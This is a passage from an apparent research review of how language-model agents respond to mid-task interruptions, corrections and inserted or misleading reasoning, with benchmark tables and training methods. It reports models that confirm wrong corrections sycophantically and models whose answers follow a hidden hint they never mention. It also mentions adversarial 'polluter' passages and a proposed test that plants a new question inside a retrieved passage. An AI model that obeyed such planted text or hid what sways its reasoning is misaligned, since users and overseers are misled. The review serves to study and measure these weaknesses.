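3. If the agent answers before the last message has arrived, the software deletes that answer and sends the next message.
4. After the last message, the agent has four more turns. If it still hasn't answered, it has to do so without another search.
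5. The agent earns the reward if its final answer matches the key.

Deleting the early answers improved accuracy on interrupted questions. When the software kept them in the context along with the reasoning behind them, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 37.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.3% to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. Keeping only the reasoning lowered it by one or two points. This fits the tendency of models to copy what is already in their context, since a finished answer is easy to repeat. In a product, though, the user may already have read the early answer, and the next message may refer to it.

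### Accuracy when the question changes

The benchmark, SteerSearch-Bench, has about 22,500 questions from four datasets, and each question takes several facts to answer. GPT-5.4 split every question into a chain of two to five messages, the last of which has the same answer as the original question. Only the agent's final answer is scored, and it has to match the answer key exactly, apart from details such as capitalization.

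The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four datasets when the agent receives the original question, all the messages at the start, or the messages one by one as interruptions.

| Model | Training | Original question | All messages at the start | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| | SteerSearch | 36.1 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Search-R1 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
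| | SteerSearch | 42.3 | 38.7 | 44.6 |

SteerSearch raised accuracy under interruption by 20.2 points for the smaller model and 8.0 for the larger. The smaller model's gain is unlikely to be luck, because over three training runs it averaged 34.5% with SteerSearch and 13.3% with Search-R1. SteerSearch did not lower average accuracy on seven datasets of uninterrupted questions, where the smaller model averaged 42.2% with SteerSearch and 40.5% with Search-R1, and the larger averaged 47.3% and 47.2%.

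Interruptions seem to cause only a small part of the difficulty. With Search-R1, the smaller model lost most of its accuracy when it received the messages as a list at the start, and the larger one did slightly better with interruptions than with the list. Working out which of several questions to answer is apparently harder. An agent could reasonably answer all of them, but exact matching would mark that as wrong. SteerSearch may therefore partly teach agents the benchmark's rule that only the last message counts.

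Training on split questions is not enough by itself. Thakur and colleagues retrained Search-R1 on the SteerSearch questions, giving it each chain of messages all at once. When interrupted, the smaller model scored 17.3%, still 14 points behind SteerSearch. The larger one scored 34.3%, slightly worse than ordinary Search-R1.

The messages can also make a question easier. One original question is when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. In the split version, the user first asks who wrote the poem and then what year Edgar Allan Poe enlisted, which gives away the first answer. This may explain why Qwen3-4B, after SteerSearch, did better with interruptions than with the original questions. The giveaways also show that this user never really changes their mind, since every message is a step towards a goal that GPT-5.4 had from the start.

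### A reward for turning to the new question

A reward for the final answer doesn't show the agent where it went wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore tested an additional reward, the contrastive context reward, for reasoning that moves towards the user's latest message:

$$\Delta(h) = \text{sim}(h, p) - \text{sim}(h, n), \qquad r_k = \tanh\left(\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \Delta(h)\right)$$

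$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1 \sum_k r_k$$

Here $H$ is the set of reasoning blocks scored after interruption $k$, and $h$ is one of them. The text $p$ contains all the user's messages including the new one, and $n$ contains only the earlier ones. A separate model with fixed weights turns each text into a vector, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The function tanh keeps $r_k$ between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. $R$ is the total reward, and $r_{\text{answer}}$ is the reward for the final answer.

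Suppose the agent writes two blocks after the question about the mountain. The first has a similarity of 0.80 to $p$ and 0.60 to $n$, and the second has 0.70 and 0.65. The differences, 0.20 and 0.05, have a mean of 0.125. If $\lambda$ is 4, then $r_k$ is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, which adds 0.046 to the total. An agent that returns to the question about the body might have a mean difference of −0.10 and lose 0.038. If a right answer earns 1, it still matters far more than these adjustments, since even four interruptions add less than 0.4 in total.

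The reward measures how closely the agent's output resembles the new question, so an agent can increase it by restating that question, whether or not it finds anything. Restating the question may still help, because it puts the right question close to the answer.

With this reward, accuracy under interruption rose from 31.3% to 39.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 44.6% to 45.1% for Qwen3-4B. Each figure comes from a single training run. Another version of the reward averaged 38.3% over three runs of the smaller model, compared with 34.5% without any such reward, so a gain of about 4 points is better supported than one of 8 points. There is little sign that the reward helped the larger model. Thakur and colleagues tried six versions on it, and five scored below plain SteerSearch. They chose the sixth, which scored the reported 45.1%, partly for its score on the same benchmark.

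It helped the smaller model most on long chains. With five messages, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 26.9%.

Thakur and colleagues also measured anchoring, which they counted whenever the agent's reasoning and first search after an interruption stayed closer to the old messages than to the new set. The extra reward lowered the rate of anchoring from 15.3% to 3.6% for the smaller model and from 6.5% to 4.8% for the larger. The measure used the same similarity model as the reward, so the drop mainly confirms that training increased what it rewarded. Without the extra reward, the smaller model anchored after 15.3% of interruptions by this measure, yet got more than two-thirds of its final answers wrong. Either most of its errors had other causes, or the measure misses many cases of anchoring.

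### Larger models and conversations written by people

The next table shows accuracy under interruption for the other models, without the extra reward. The untrained models had the same search tool but no SFT or RL for search.

| Model | Untrained | Search-R1 | SteerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8 | 15.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.8 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | – | 23.0 | 31.7 |

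Training the 7B model on fixed questions raised its accuracy on ordinary questions from 27.3% to 44.0% but lowered its accuracy under interruption from 21.8% to 15.1%. This is a single run, but unusually direct evidence that training a model to work alone can make it less receptive. The 14B model did not show the same loss, and SteerSearch improved it less, so models that are much larger may need this training less. On Gemma, the extra reward raised accuracy by almost 10 more points and also improved ordinary search.

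To test on messages that GPT-5.4 had not written, Thakur and colleagues used about 200 conversations from TopiOCQA, a dataset in which people ask each other questions and gradually change topics. One conversation starts with a question about the DVD release of the film *Dunkirk* and ends, 13 questions later, with one about what a species of whale eats. The software delivered each question after the first as an interruption and scored the last answer.

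With Qwen2.5-3B, exact-match accuracy was 11.4% for SteerSearch and 6.9% for Search-R1. With Qwen3-4B, it was 13.9% and 3.5%. When GPT-5.5 judged the answers and accepted different wordings, SteerSearch's scores on the two models rose to 25.9% and 30.2%, and Search-R1's rose to 11.9% and 6.4%. SteerSearch therefore helps with questions that people wrote, though the agents still failed on most conversations. The timing was still artificial, because the people who wrote these questions were taking turns rather than interrupting. The gains are also limited to question answering from Wikipedia, which is narrower transfer than RL2F's from mathematics dialogues to puzzles and games.

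### Interruptions that are always legitimate

Every message in the training and the benchmark is a legitimate request, and following the latest one is always right. The experiments therefore measure receptiveness but not robustness to misleading feedback. The model would receive the same extra reward for turning towards a false or harmful message, and Thakur and colleagues advise care with unsafe requests.

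In a simple test, the agent would find that Dunbar played for the Globetrotters, and the user would then say it was another team and ask how many countries that team has visited. A good agent would point out the conflict before answering. A second test could put the new question inside a retrieved passage, where the agent should ignore it.

### Agents that have already acted

A search agent that changes course leaves nothing behind except text. An agent that operates websites may already have filled in forms and changed settings. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests such agents on 165 tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a map service and the coding site GitLab. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways, and the researchers checked the messages by hand:

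- In an addition, the first request is incomplete and the user later supplies the missing detail.
- In a revision, the first request contains a mistake and the user corrects it.
- In a retraction, the first request has an extra condition and the user drops it.

The software first ran each task without interruption. It then replayed the run, delivered the user's message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures.

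| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 19.4 |

The study has no runs in which the agent received the complete and correct request from the start, so the effect of the interruption can't be separated from the difficulty of the task. In some runs, the message never came, and the agent was still scored against the user's final request. Opus completed 2.4% of the revision tasks without the message, so almost all its success on them came from using the correction. It completed 30.3% of the retraction tasks without the message. The researchers had required every message to change the right answer, so either some of the extra conditions made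 no difference or the agent ignored them.

Acting on websites is different because an agent that accepts a user's new message must also find and undo whatever it did under the old request. In one example on the map service, the user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer, and adds partway through that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The failing agent leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so the site still shows the route and travel times for the old request. The successful agent changes the field and has the site recalculate the route.

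Most agents that recovered did so within about ten actions of the message. Agents that failed often spent more effort than they would have without the message. On addition tasks that Haiku failed either way, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average with the message than without it.

In a separate set of runs, the user's full request arrived in three corrections of mixed types. Opus then completed 41.8% of tasks, about 10 points or more below its scores with a single message, and Mistral completed 13.9%. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as with one message. Several changes in a row seem to be harder for some models, though the tasks were reworded differently in these runs, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The paper also reports that large models cope better with late interruptions than smaller ones do, but the evidence is weak because the supporting table has identical rows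 for different models.

### Steering in deployed products

Users can already redirect several commercial systems while they work. Thakur and colleagues cite two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, as examples. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says that users can steer the coding model during a task "without losing context". A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* announced that ChatGPT would outline its plan at the start of longer tasks, and that users could add instructions or change its direction before it finished. The outline lets users correct the plan before the model has done most of the work.

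OpenAI warns developers that a steering message to a GPT-6 model doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. The message also has to wait for any result or approval the model needs from the developer's application. A user who writes "don't send that email" may therefore be too late, even if the model is perfectly receptive.

Developers also choose when a message takes effect. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes two modes for its Copilot agents. A steering message takes effect during the current turn, after any tool call the agent has already committed to. A queued message, which is the default, waits until the turn is over. If an application keeps the default, a correction may reach the agent only after it has finished the work the correction was meant to change.

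OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 includes dozens of benchmark scores in areas such as coding, computer use and long documents, but none measures how well the model follows a message sent partway through a response. OpenAI's developer guide to steering doesn't include one either.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its limits. OpenAI says that Astra is better at taking in new requirements and answering side questions without dropping the larger task. The earlier models' failure is the reverse of answer-target anchoring, and it resembles the objective displacement that Modi and colleagues found in voice assistants. SteerSearch-Bench would not detect it, because an agent that answers only the last message gets full marks. Training on that reward might even encourage it.

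## Tests of following good guidance and recovering from bad

SteerSearch-Bench tests only whether a model follows new messages. Li and Goyal tested both how well models follow good guidance and how well they recover from bad guidance. They define guidability as how often starting a model's trace with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning lets it solve a problem it almost never solves alone. Recoverability is how often a model returns to correct reasoning after a distracting passage appears in its trace.

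Nothing in the trace marks the inserted passages as another author's work, so these tests don't measure sycophancy.

### Building a test item

To test recoverability, Li and Goyal start from a question that the model answers correctly:

1. They cut the model's trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. They add a new line beginning "Wait. Let me think".
3. They follow it with the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question.
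4. The model continues from there, and they check its answer to the original question.

In the baker's problem, the trace might reach "17 × 6 = 102" and then switch to several paragraphs about the speed of a train. A model that returns to the rolls answers 57, but one that keeps working on the train gets the wrong answer, so the researchers don't need a judge to confirm that the passage is misleading.

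The guidability test uses problems that the model solves at most once in eight attempts. The model's reasoning starts with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-235B. For example, a problem might give a polynomial $p$ of degree 5 with $p(n) = n/(n^2-1)$ for $n = 2, 3, \dots, 7$, and ask for $p(8)$. The borrowed part might show that $(x^2-1)\,p(x) - x$ is zero at those six values, and then break off. The model then has to find the remaining factor and calculate $p(8) = 3/56$.

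In both tests, the model produces the rest of the trace $r'$ and an answer $a'$ from the same kind of input:

$$(r', a') \sim M(\cdot \mid q,\ r_{\text{own}} \oplus r_{\text{ins}})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r_{\text{own}}$ is the part of the model's own trace before the cut, and $r_{\text{ins}}$ is the inserted passage. In the guidability test, $r_{\text{own}}$ is empty because the model's own reasoning might already contain the mistake that makes the model fail.

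The main scores use problems shared by all the models in a test. For recoverability, these are problems that every model solves in all eight attempts when nothing distracts it, and for guidability, they are problems that every model solves in at most one of eight attempts. The five models strongest at mathematics failed too few problems to be included in the guidability test.

### Benchmark scores do not predict recovery

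Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Mean recoverability was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding, though the coding results cover 14 of the models. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics benchmarks | Recoverability, mathematics | Guidability, mathematics | Recoverability, coding | Guidability, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
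| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | – | 43.0 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | – | 47.9 | – |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 9.2 | 40.7 | – |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 6.1 | 77.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 65.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 | 3.4 | 74.6 | 20.9 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 3.0 | 40.6 | 24.1 |

A model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will cope with text in its trace that it did not write. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks but recovered from only a third of the distractions, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a twentieth of the parameters, recovered from almost all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored nearly as high on the benchmarks as AM-Thinking-32B and recovered 87.8% of the time.

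Most models scored about the same when the distractors came from five other models. AM-Thinking-32B scored 33.9% with these distractors, so a special susceptibility to its own style doesn't explain its weakness.

### Why the first paragraph matters

Distractors did the most damage at the start of the trace. R1-Qwen-32B recovered in 21.0% of cases when the distractor came first, 70.5% when it came a fifth of the way through, and 90.5% when it came three-fifths of the way through.

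Li and Goyal attribute this to how models begin their reasoning. The first paragraph usually restates the question without solving any of it. If the distractor comes first, the trace opens with the wrong question, the right one appears only in the prompt, and the model's later reasoning builds on the wrong one. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace in front of the distractor, R1-Qwen-32B's score at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5%, and AM-Thinking-32B's rose from 16.5% to 55.0%.

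The explanation is plausible for distractions at the start, but it fits the results at later positions less well. A trace cut at 40% already contains its first paragraph, yet R1-Qwen-1.5B rose from 64% to 91% there. At the 80% mark, 11 of the 15 models did worse in the new version. Something besides the presence of the first paragraph must differ between the two versions. Li and Goyal also write that every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B averaged at least 83.5% after the change, but their table lists QwQ-32B at 79.0%, slightly lower than before.

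### Guides that already contain the answer

No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems with a guide's help. Scores were higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, when each model worked on all the problems that were too hard for it. But 18.6% of the guiding passages for those problems had already reached the right answer, so a model could score by copying it.

Li and Goyal report that models often reject right answers contained in a guide's trace and move to a wrong path. Their totals prove this only for R1-Qwen-1.5B when it received 80% of the trace. In that test, 46.2% of the passages contained the answer, but the model solved only 43.0% of the problems. Every other score is higher than the share of passages with an answer, so those totals can't show whether the model rejected any right answers.

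In coding, Qwen3-1.7B solved 47.3% of the shared problems with guidance. To measure how much reasoning by this model and six others contributed, Li and Goyal closed the trace right after the guiding passage, forcing an immediate answer. They conclude that with longer guiding passages, most models did as well or better without further reasoning. But their figures show this for only three of the seven models with 80% of the guide's trace, and for none with 60% or less. Averaged over all lengths, reasoning after the guide added between 0.3 and 14.3 points. Some models therefore do use a guide in coding, but the two from DeepScaleR and DeepMath gain almost nothing from further reasoning.

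### Resistance or lack of ability

A model that fails a problem seven or eight times may be unable to finish it even from a good start. Several results suggest that this inability explains most of the low scores in mathematics. With guidance, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 28.4% of its own hard problems but only 3.0% of the shared ones, which much larger models had also failed to solve. Guidance from a model's own teacher, whose style it had learned to imitate, didn't help more than guidance from other models.

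Von Recum and colleagues made one of their disruptive insertions into a trace, then had a different model continue it. They used problems that all their models could normally solve. Success depended far more on the model that finished the trace than on the one that started it. A 1.5B model reached the right answer in 65.3% of cases when it continued its own trace and 67.1% when it continued one begun by QwQ-32B, while QwQ-32B succeeded in 97.1% of cases when it continued the small model's trace.

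Li and Goyal also gave models guides for problems the models always solved without help, and scores were between 98.1% and 99.7%. They infer that the obstacle was ability rather than unfamiliar text. The scores rule out serious harm from a correct passage in another model's style, but a model could score just as well by ignoring the guide. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) provides slightly more direct evidence that models can take over each other's work. It found that a model of similar or lesser capacity could often continue a partial trace from a stronger one in the same family.

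Guidability is therefore a poor measure of receptiveness unless researchers also check that the model succeeds when the question includes the missing step. The scores also lack a baseline for success without a guide, which is an estimated 12.5% for a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts.

### Three training experiments

The 15 models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them can't show what makes recovery weak. Li and Goyal ran three experiments in mathematics to separate the causes.

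In the first, Li and Goyal used SFT to train small Qwen2.5 models on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups of students had similar benchmark scores and guidability, but after 300 training steps AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often. This happened with students of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the training traces had correct answers, so the weakness must come from how the teacher reasons. Li and Goyal don't identify the habit responsible, but it could be how often a trace restates the question or expresses doubt. Expressing doubt helped models recover in tests by von Recum and colleagues.

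In the second experiment, Li and Goyal trained AM-Thinking-32B's 1.5B and 3B students further with GRPO once SFT had stopped helping. Recoverability rose by 15.3–28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Guidability rose by 8.3–8.7 points and the benchmark score by 5.4–7.6. Li and Goyal suggest that SFT shows a model only successful reasoning, while RL lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering.

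RL doesn't guarantee this, because AM-Thinking-32B had been trained with RL on 54,000 questions. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, found no benefit from ordinary RL either. They tested Qwen3-4B on 100 problems, each with one wrong step at the start of the reasoning. The untrained model solved 20%, the model trained with ordinary RL solved 19%, and a model whose RL had included flawed starts solved 24%. Both trained models solved 41% of normal problems. They conclude in the abstract that conventional training makes models easier to mislead, but the drop from 20% to 19% is one problem, and the standard error is about 4 points. The training was also very short, at 150 steps with two attempts per problem.

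LIMO-32B, which had learned to reason from 817 carefully chosen examples, had the lowest recoverability of any model tested. In a third experiment, on training data, Li and Goyal trained 3B models on sets of 600 to 800 selected examples and on broader sets of 8,000 to 8,800. The small sets made recovery erratic, though not always poor. Two checkpoints (saved stages of the same training run) could have similar benchmark scores and very different recoverability. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score could therefore get one that recovers well or one that recovers poorly, and LIMO-32B's low recoverability may partly reflect which checkpoint its makers released.

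### Why both scores could rise together

In the GRPO experiment, models got better at both resisting distractions and using guidance, which suggests that a developer need not choose between the two. If models differed only in how far they trust inserted text, training that helped them resist distractions would have made them worse at using guidance.

However, the tests can't establish that, because the distractor is about a different problem and the guide is about the right one. A model can pass both tests by following whatever is on topic, which would also lead it to accept an on-topic error such as "17 × 6 is 112". The gain in guidability was also only a little larger than the gain on ordinary benchmarks, so much of it may come from improved mathematical ability.

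In other models, recoverability rose without a similar rise in guidability. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with further RL training. Their recoverability is 22 to 27 points higher than R1-Qwen-1.5B's in mathematics and 25 to 34 points higher in coding. Their guidability is at most about 1 point higher in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

### Distractions that look right

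Models recover much less often from a wrong hint about the actual problem than from an off-topic passage. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) cut off correct reasoning traces on GSM8K school problems partway through and had GPT-5 rewrite roughly the next tenth of each trace so that it read smoothly but contained an error. They used only problems that the model had solved four times out of four. Four models then reached the right answer in only 12% to 15% of cases. One of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 14.7% here, compared with 85.9% with Li and Goyal's off-topic passages. The two tests used different problems, but the school problems are, if anything, easier.

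Their training method, GASP, has one model play two roles: a polluter, which corrupts a passage and earns a reward if the solver fails, and a solver, which earns a reward for the right answer. At first the solver fails so often that many groups of attempts contain no success for GRPO to learn from. The researchers therefore give the model both the original and corrupted passages, have it write a short repair, and train it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone.

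Qwen3-4B recovered in 13.8% of cases before training, 40.5% after the two-role game alone, and 98.2% when its own repairs were added. With repairs written by GPT-5, it recovered in only 61.4%, probably because they were less like what the model would write. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on normal problems also rose, from 77.2% to 82.9%.

This is the reverse of RL2F, where feedback was almost always right. Every passage the polluter writes is meant to mislead, so the solver loses nothing by distrusting all of them. The study didn't insert correct passages by another author to see whether the trained model would still use them.

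Misleading text can also sway a model without containing any single obvious error. Macar and colleagues collected traces in which a model reached a wrong answer because of a hint attributed to a professor, but never mentioned the hint. They then added increasingly long portions of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Because they had selected traces that ended in the wrong answer, the result shows how such a bias builds up but not how common it is.

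### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

The polynomial problem above comes from *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). Yang, Lee and colleagues placed four kinds of passage at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue.

| Kind | The inserted passage for the polynomial problem |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambles about working step by step and never mentions a polynomial |
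| Irrelevant | Answers a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Finds $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3, which is 1/15 |
| Incorrect | Works on the right question but arrives at 1/9 |

When asked directly, the larger models could almost always tell that an irrelevant passage dealt with another question, but they were much worse at spotting incorrect passages. Every kind of bad passage lowered accuracy, even the kinds the models could recognise. Accuracy fell most after irrelevant passages, incorrect ones and full-length misdirecting ones, with a relative drop of 92% in the worst case. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

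Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures on short irrelevant passages. In 28, the model continued with the inserted topic. Although 29 of the 30 traces contained self-checking, the model checked its work on that topic without noticing that nobody had asked about it.

An instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts barely changed the results. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages. Even then, accuracy on those passages was only about half its normal level.

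These findings seem to contradict those of von Recum and colleagues, whose models recovered from nearly everything, including the openings of unrelated traces. The position of the inserted text probably explains much of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues inserted text no earlier than a tenth of the way through, after the model had usually restated the question, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted their passages before the model had written anything. Von Recum and colleagues' insertions were also mostly a single paragraph long. The placement of "Wait" may matter as well. Li and Goyal put it before the distractor, which makes the new topic look like a deliberate change of course, whereas putting it afterward prompts the model to reconsider.

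### Following wrong text and rejecting right text

In the AIME experiment described earlier, reasoning models doubted complete and correct solutions in their own traces, but here they followed passages about photosynthesis. Both results are possible if the models respond mainly to the form of the text. When an argument breaks off halfway, the most likely continuation is its next step, even if the argument is irrelevant to the problem. When a full trace ends with a statement that its answer is certain, the model is likely to stop and report that answer. The AIME solutions, by contrast, followed openings that may have made them look like guesses. Difficulty adds to the effect, since a model can continue an easy irrelevant passage more readily than it can verify a competition proof.

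In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced both failures with the same models and format. They took a model's own correct write-up of an AIME problem, removed the sentences that gave the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working.

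| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after a wrong start | Tokens written after a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 |

R1-Qwen-7B wrote little and mostly kept whatever it was given. Qwen3-8B reconsidered at length, which helped it recover from more of the wrong starts but also led it to go wrong after more than a quarter of the correct ones. With only two models, other differences between them could be responsible. Still, the results are what we would expect if a general readiness to doubt makes a model more robust but less receptive. This pattern appeared when the right and wrong passages were about the same problem and differed by a single number.

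## Training a model to accept right corrections and reject wrong ones

Whether it pays to make a model more doubtful depends on how often it receives right and wrong feedback. Let $s$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly at first, $q$ the chance that a wrong answer meets a right correction, and $r$ the chance that a right answer meets a wrong one. The model accepts right corrections at rate $a$ (its receptiveness) and wrong ones at rate $b$, so its robustness to misleading feedback is $1-b$. If every correction it accepts becomes its answer, feedback changes its accuracy by

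$$(1-s)\,q\,a - s\,r\,b$$

With the invented values $s = 0.8$, $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, a cautious model with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$ gains 8.2 points. A trusting model with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$ gains 11.4 points, although it accepts six times as many of the wrong corrections. If $r$ rises to 0.5, the cautious model still gains 5 points, but the trusting model loses 7.8. The two models perform equally well when $r$ is 0.18.

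The same sum applies to training such as RL2F, where $r$ is close to zero. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on conversations in which the user always offers the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The trained model also confirmed wrong answers, a result that an earlier study had found too.

### Persuasion-balanced training

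Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both kinds of correction. Their models are not reasoning models, and other language models did the persuading. They built the training data from trivia questions:

1. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answer a question without seeing the other's answer. When the second model could see the first one's answer, it usually just agreed.
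2. The models take turns to persuade and to listen. The persuader writes separate replies that appeal to logic, to emotion and to its own credibility, and the listener writes one receptive reply and one resistant one. Each reply starts a new branch of the dialogue.
3. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
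5. Two replies to the same message that give different answers form a preference pair, in which the higher score wins.

In symbols, the score of a reply $y$ is

$$v(y) = c(y) + \sum_{y'} v(y')$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the direct responses to $y$. A right reply that leads to two more right replies scores 3. As described, this favours replies that keep an argument going, because a reply that ends it in agreement has nothing below it to add points. That may be one reason why pairs that taught resistance outnumbered the others.

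The researchers discarded some resistance pairs to balance them with the acceptance pairs. They then trained the models by SFT on the winning replies, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs. For comparison, they also trained models on only resistance pairs or only acceptance pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on new dialogues made in the same way.

| Model | Training | Right answer, wrong correction | Wrong answer, right correction | Overall |
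|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| | Acceptance only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| | Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| | Both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| | Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| | Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| | Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

After resistance training alone, the models lost most of their ability to accept right corrections. The 70B model also became slightly worse at keeping right answers, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Acceptance training improved acceptance only for the 70B model, although the paper describes the improvement as general. Training for both resistance and acceptance gave each of the three models tested its best overall score.

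The gains carried over to other tests. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. On other question sets, where an adversary argued for a falsehood over several rounds, the training reduced the share of falsehoods the model adopted from 60.8% to 22.7%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss commonsense questions with an untrained 8B model. Which model spoke first changed the pair's final accuracy by 5.3 points before the training and by 0.8 points afterwards.

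Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a regression to predict whether the trained 8B model would switch answers. It was right 96% of the time, and almost as accurate with only two inputs, the probabilities the model assigns to its own answer and to the proposed one. Whether the proposed answer was correct made no significant further difference. So the model switches when it assigns the other answer a higher probability than its own. It should therefore reject a wrong correction such as "17 × 6 is 112", to which any capable model assigns a low probability. The method is less useful for facts the model never learned, and a model confident in a wrong answer would still reject the right one. The researchers also warn that such training could make models "stubborn" and harder to control.

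### The same idea on harder questions

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and to questions where one option is safe and the others harmful (SALAD-Bench). Each dialogue had three rounds of appeals, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B either only to resist wrong appeals or also to accept right ones.

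The table's first three columns of figures are their measurements, in percent. The last two are the final accuracies given by the formula above for $q = 0.9$ and two values of $r$.

| Questions | Training | Right at first | Accepts right | Accepts wrong | Final, $r = 0.1$ | Final, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 37.4 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 89.4 | 75.0 |
| | Resist only | 36.5 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 44.4 | 43.5 |
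| | Both | 37.5 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Safety | None | 72.0 | 71.7 | 94.2 | 83.3 | 56.2 |
| | Resist only | 90.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| | Both | 89.0 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still accepted nearly three-quarters of wrong corrections. By this calculation, the untrained model, which accepts almost any correction, would end up slightly more accurate on knowledge questions. Its first answers are mostly wrong, so a wrong correction seldom replaces a right answer. Accepting wrong corrections does more harm when a model's first answers are usually right, which is increasingly common.

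A larger model, GPT-4o, accepted 85.3% of right corrections and 51.1% of wrong ones on the knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases, but that is a share of all questions, including those it got wrong at first. It kept its answer on 48.9% of the questions it first got right.

### Rewarding the change instead of the answer

The successor closest to reasoning models is *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It trains Qwen3.5 models, which write their reasoning between special tags, by RL on science questions. The model answers, receives a short message that opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, and then answers again. The tone is random, so the model can't learn that criticism means "change your answer". The reward depends on both answers:

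| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
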